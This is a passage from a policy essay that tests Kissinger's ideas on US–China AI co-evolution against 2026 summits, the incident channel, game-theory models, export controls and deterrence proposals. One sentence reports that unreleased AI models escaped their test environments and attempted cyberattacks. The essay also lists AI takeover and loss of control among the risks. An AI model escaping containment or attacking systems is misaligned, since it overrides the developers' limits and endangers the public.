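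The next official talks were held in New York in September as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the talks, Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent explained that the world's first and second AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency" (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

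Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 24 Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit seemed at first to have ended with no formal agreement on AI, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on September 25. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

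China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts, which are almost the same. Washington scheduled the next exchange "by" November and Beijing "in" November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, but China's text kept "AI".

A larger difference concerned the purpose of the dialogue. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who was asked whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI globally. He welcomed the talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel. Kissinger and Allison had wanted the two powers to set guidelines first and bring in other countries later.

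Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue as one of the eight outcomes. It reports separately from that list that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua does not say that the memorandum covers AI, though a working line between the militaries would matter if an automated system fired by mistake.

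Lonergan argues that none of this is arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. She prefers to judge it as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. That seems right, and such modest measures fit Kissinger's call for "baby steps".

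### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

A warning channel is only useful if both governments know when to use it. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each government would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent still spoke of the channel as a plan, and that he expected the coming talks to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December there was no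 public sign that the November round had taken place or that the channel was working.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a reason to expect slow progress. Leaders can endorse a dialogue, but without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, they get "a channel rather than a process". Kissinger relied heavily on presidents and their personal advisers, and said less about the officials who would have to decide whether a strange event in a data centre justified a call to Beijing.

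Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails". China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

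A day later, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and called this a major achievement of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments meant this, it would go far beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the agreement. It appears in no written statement from either side, and Xi's words about human control in the Chinese account are general and do not mention the military. In the same interview, Bessent described it as covering "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target, and said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An army could satisfy the second version by having an officer approve an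 offensive and leaving the rest to machines. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Bessent thought American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding was separate from competition. Kissinger also wanted to combine rivalry with restraint, but no one has reported talks about his 2021 idea that neither country's capacity should be dominant. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

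### What the unofficial talks achieved

Track II talks on AI were already under way when Kissinger and Allison proposed an advisory group modeled on such talks. By the summer of 2026, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been running a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years.

Participants in the dialogue make modest claims for it. David Edelman of MIT, who spoke with Hass on the Brookings podcast, said it rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Officials do not have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of every question, so outsiders can explore where policies might overlap. Governments can then take up the ideas or deny any connection with them. Hass said progress had been "very jagged", with sudden improvements after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Neither man named a government decision that came out of the talks.

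The experts could point to agreement about the dangers. Edelman said that both sides worry about terrorists or other non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that he had heard Chinese participants admit that the technology was moving faster than their government could follow. On the Chinese side, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, where Xiao is deputy director, warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The official talks in 2026 took up some of the same subjects. The experts' discussions may have helped bring this about, but Mythos had also made cyberattacks a top concern, and governments would probably have discussed them anyway.

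### The proposals and the record

The table covers the steps that Kissinger proposed in 2023, in The Economist and with Allison, for the two countries to take together.

| Proposed | Done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The presidents discuss AI with each other | Biden and Xi in 2023 and 2024; Trump and Xi in 2026 | | |
| Each appoints a few advisers with rapid access to the other's | | Both governments announced an incident channel in September 2026, but had not said by mid-November who would staff it | |
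| Each side shows the other something of its new capabilities | | | Bessent expected talks on assessing models; neither side has reported such an exchange |
| The leaders create an advisory group of scientists and other thinkers | | Unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua talks exist, but the leaders did not create them | |
| Formal negotiations begin among countries with advanced AI | | | The two governments have agreed only to exchange views |
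| An international agency like the one for atomic energy | | | No joint plan for one |

The first row may overstate how closely the talks matched the proposal. Kissinger and Allison wanted each president to explain his own country's safeguards, and neither government has published enough to show whether any president did.

The two countries may be diverging on the proposed agency. China has proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation, while participants at a recent G7 meeting suggested a US-led coalition to shape the rules. Edelman heard delegates at a United Nations conference in Geneva call for an atomic energy agency for AI. He doubted that an international body could keep up when national governments were struggling to, and noted that private companies, not states, had built the technology.

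## Whether co-evolution suits rivalry over AI

### Could one country remove the other?

In 2011 Kissinger could argue from geography that neither the United States nor China would push the other out of Asia, but geography is less reassuring about AI. Many supporters of an AI race expect that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, will gain a lead that other countries could neither resist nor overcome. If they are right, Kissinger's first premise fails.

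Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that such a lead would be hard to get. If AI capability advanced in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner would need to be far ahead. Staying far ahead is difficult because a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the leader's model. AI companies generally rate a 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, which is too low to stop theft by a well-resourced government. A frightened rival might also attack the leader's data centres.

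Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, likewise expects "a thousand incremental steps" rather than one leap. He thinks AI will advance unevenly across fields, and that discoveries will take years to become products or weapons. But a thousand steps in a single year could leave a follower as helpless as one leap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that each AI system might find more efficient ways to train the next, so that a small lead grows. They call it an open question whether anyone could get far enough ahead. Neither they nor Mazarr estimate the probability.

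Politicians often talk as if winning in AI would be decisive. Lonergan quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, warning that the choice to export American chips was "possibly decisive in the AI race". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race driven by this expectation would itself endanger the United States.

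The first premise probably still holds, but it now depends on the two countries staying close in AI capability, which American policy aims to prevent. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because the balance of power survives if both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time.

### What a race costs

Kissinger's second premise concerned war, which would ruin both countries, whereas a race to develop AI benefits the competitors while it is under way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Supporters of racing also expect earlier cures for disease, and they argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study.

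The harms are less certain and mostly come later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by AI that people cannot control, misuse by whoever does control it, a preventive war, a series of shocks that breaks down institutions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first. Faster development also leaves less time for safety work, since doubling the pace halves the time researchers have to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

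Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. Each country gets 3 if both hold back. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1 rather than the 2 that supporters of racing would assign, because of the dangers. Racing is still the better choice for each country whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they argue that a country's own conduct affects whether its rival does. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that a catastrophe such as human extinction would be worse than losing to the rival, in which case holding back alone could be the better choice.

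In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong propose a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Neither gains by abandoning the stag if the other stays, so they need only confidence in each other. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that this holds only if each state is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too.

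Which game fits the rivalry depends on whether a country would gain more by racing alone than by joint restraint, which in turn depends on how much a lead is worth. Kissinger's second premise is sound for the two countries taken together, but it doesn't give either government a reason to stop first.

### Shared dangers and export controls

Kissinger's own diplomacy offers some support for the third premise, that rivals can pursue shared interests. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* points out that Kissinger and Nixon reached agreements with Moscow while the United States was fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. Graham Allison, Kissinger's co-author on AI arms control, gives a closer parallel in *The National Insecurity of AI*. He recalls that the United States developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from using its nuclear weapons without the president's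 authorisation, and then had an interest in the Soviet Union having similar locks.

Terrorist misuse of AI and loss of control over it are shared dangers of this kind. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can benefit from safety talks without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Even an administration set on winning has kept some AI safety work. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Washington narrowed its efforts to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems act as intended) because failures there could threaten national security.

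Export controls make cooperation harder. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A month after Kissinger and Allison's article appeared, The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) cited these controls against their argument, calling it "an unlikely proposition" that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while enforcing controls aimed at China.

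American policy has since gone back and forth. In December 2025 Trump allowed companies such as Nvidia to sell high-end chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). In November 2026 his administration tightened the rules again. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* proposes banning all sales of advanced AI chips to China, on the grounds that nobody can meaningfully separate civilian from military uses there. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, which would keep the American advantage steady rather than maximize it.

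The AI Frontiers plan is closer to the mutual adjustment that Kissinger wanted, but it would keep China in second place. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves China permanently second. They say Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" China to encourage a deal. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept apart from the economic contest. Her advice suits talks about terrorists and accidents, where both sides gain anyway. A joint slowdown might well need some pressure, but pressure would also confirm the suspicion of many in Beijing that the US wants to contain China. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt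 at containment. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that an American who brought up US–Soviet nuclear cooperation at a meeting in Beijing was told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The military value of AI is another obstacle. Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control usually succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep far more terrible weapons because nothing else is as effective politically. By that standard, governments will resist limits on models that help them fight or gather intelligence.

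Even when Washington and Beijing agree that a danger exists, they can understand it differently. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Party's own security as well as to international security, so "human control" may have a more political meaning in Beijing. This is Friedberg's old objection about the Party's hold on power, applied to AI. The third premise is therefore strongest where cooperation requires neither country to give up any capability, as in guarding models against theft by terrorists.

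### Time and control

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Kissinger wanted presidents to build confidence gradually through trusted advisers. Allison wrote in 2024 that AI was advancing so fast that the path from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb seemed "anachronistic". Goldstein and Salib report that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

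Governments cannot simply work faster to keep up, because legislation and public debate take time, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Leaders may also cut corners if they think time is short. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

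Kissinger also relied on leaders being able to keep their promises. According to Allison, private companies own the advanced chips and decide which models to train and which risks to accept. He called nationalising the companies "sheer fantasy" and expected that, short of a catastrophic failure, Washington would limit AI no better than it had limited social media. Thorbecke thinks the companies feel more pressure from one another than from China. A president who promised Xi restraint would therefore need power over several competing firms. The executives' appeal makes this somewhat easier, because a company afraid to slow down alone may accept a rule that also binds its competitors.

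### A repeated game

A simple repeated game, which does not come from Kissinger, illustrates how the first and fourth premises depend on each other. In each round, two governments choose whether to hold back or race. Each gets R if both hold back and P if both race. A government that races while the other holds back gets T, where T > R > P. Each government values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. If either ever races, cooperation ends for good.

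A government that always holds back gets R in every round, worth R/(1−δ) in total. One that breaks the arrangement gets T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good when:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The more a government can gain by cheating, the more it has to care about the future for restraint to last. With R=3, P=1 and T=5, the threshold is 0.5, so restraint can last if each government cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. If T rises to 11, the threshold rises to 0.8.

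Patience depends partly on circumstances. A president near the end of a term, or one who expects someone to win the AI race within a year, has little reason to value later rounds. Rapid AI progress can therefore make cooperation harder in two ways, by raising T (the payoff from defecting) and lowering δ (the weight given to later rounds).

A decisive lead would be worse for restraint than a large T. The calculation works only because the cheated government can start racing too, which lowers the cheat's payoff to P. If that government can no longer race, the winner keeps getting T, and restraint is not the better choice however patient the winner is. In this sense, the fourth premise depends on the first.

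The game leaves out uncertainty about what the other side is doing. If a government could race unnoticed for two rounds before its rival responded, the two thresholds would rise to about 0.71 and 0.89. A mistaken report of cheating would also end cooperation, just as a true one would. The game also leaves out companies, third countries, and accidents that hurt everyone. Passing the threshold makes restraint possible rather than likely, because two governments that each expect the other to race will both keep racing.

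More detailed models give mixed support. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable when governments think the risks of speeding up outweigh the advantage of being first. But they assume that both governments have the same information and direct their countries' AI development, and both assumptions are doubtful. In Root's US–China model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), repeated play makes the rivalry less stable, but conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

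### Three rival frames

Those who see the AI rivalry as a race for primacy recommend moving quickly at home and denying technology to the rival. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Racing is reasonable if the United States can gain a decisive lead and China will race whatever the United States does. If either assumption is wrong, racing gives China a reason to speed up, and if Beijing comes to expect subjugation, it may have a reason to attack first. Winning the race also would not ensure that the winner could control its own system.

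Chinese outlets have published objections to the word "race". Edemilson Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, argues that the word hides how much AI depends on research, chips and open software that cross borders. If each side assumes that restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to both. American restrictions then push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress persuades Washington to restrict more. China-US Focus also describes a prisoner's dilemma, and blames an American shift from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas". Paraná's argument resembles what Kissinger said about Crowe. It is also convenient for the country that is behind. China's own latest five-year plan, quoted by Lonergan, calls on China to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

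Arms control with verification would settle who holds back and by how much, which co-evolution leaves open. Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some uses. To check compliance, they suggest intrusive inspections, rules about the visible features of weapons, or limits on computing hardware. But inspections might expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit, and accidents can end restraint. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Lamberth and Scharre also find that an agreement's legal status matters little, and that states comply mainly because they fear the other side will respond in kind. This suggests that the informal adjustments Kissinger favoured could work, but only where each side can see what the other does.

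Schmidt, Kissinger's co-author, has backed a harsher approach. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it. This has the advantage of not requiring trust. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

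AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this kind of deterrence needs reliable knowledge of the rival's progress, which is hard to get. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and the threat may not be credible. Mazarr objects that Cold War deterrence rested on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas this kind depends on readiness to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to build stability on the same fear that *Genesis* had said might drive a government to secret sabotage.

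Mazarr's alternative is closer to co-evolution. He wants the two countries to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States keeps up in AI, improves its intelligence and protects its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks. This protection does not require Beijing's agreement, so it would still be useful if the promises failed. But investment meant only to keep up may look to the other side like racing.

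### More than two countries

Kissinger had a practical reason for starting with two countries. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control is easier when fewer states have to agree, and that in the Cold War the two superpowers could agree on terms and bring in other countries. Starting with two countries still makes sense for the largest models, as long as few countries can train them.

Co-evolution makes less sense for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and the developer cannot recall. Capable ones are now widely available. Washington and Beijing could guard their best systems perfectly and still not stop a terrorist group from using a downloaded model. They could agree to test models for dangerous abilities before release, but for this to work, developers elsewhere would have to do the same. Beijing might also be reluctant to restrict its releases because, according to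 Mazarr, Chinese experts expect open models to bring lasting influence over AI networks around the world.

Other states also have bargaining power. The Strategist noted in 2023 that the West and Taiwan held most advanced chips, so export controls already depended on more than one government. It suggested starting with the Australia Group, an alliance that coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and extending its work to AI models that could help people make such weapons.

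The two powers also disagree about how much say other countries should have. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, China endorsed multilateral oversight of AI, while the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of it. Unlike his Pacific Community, Kissinger's AI proposals would have brought in other countries only later. That is harder to defend when a dangerous model can come from a country that had no part in the agreement.
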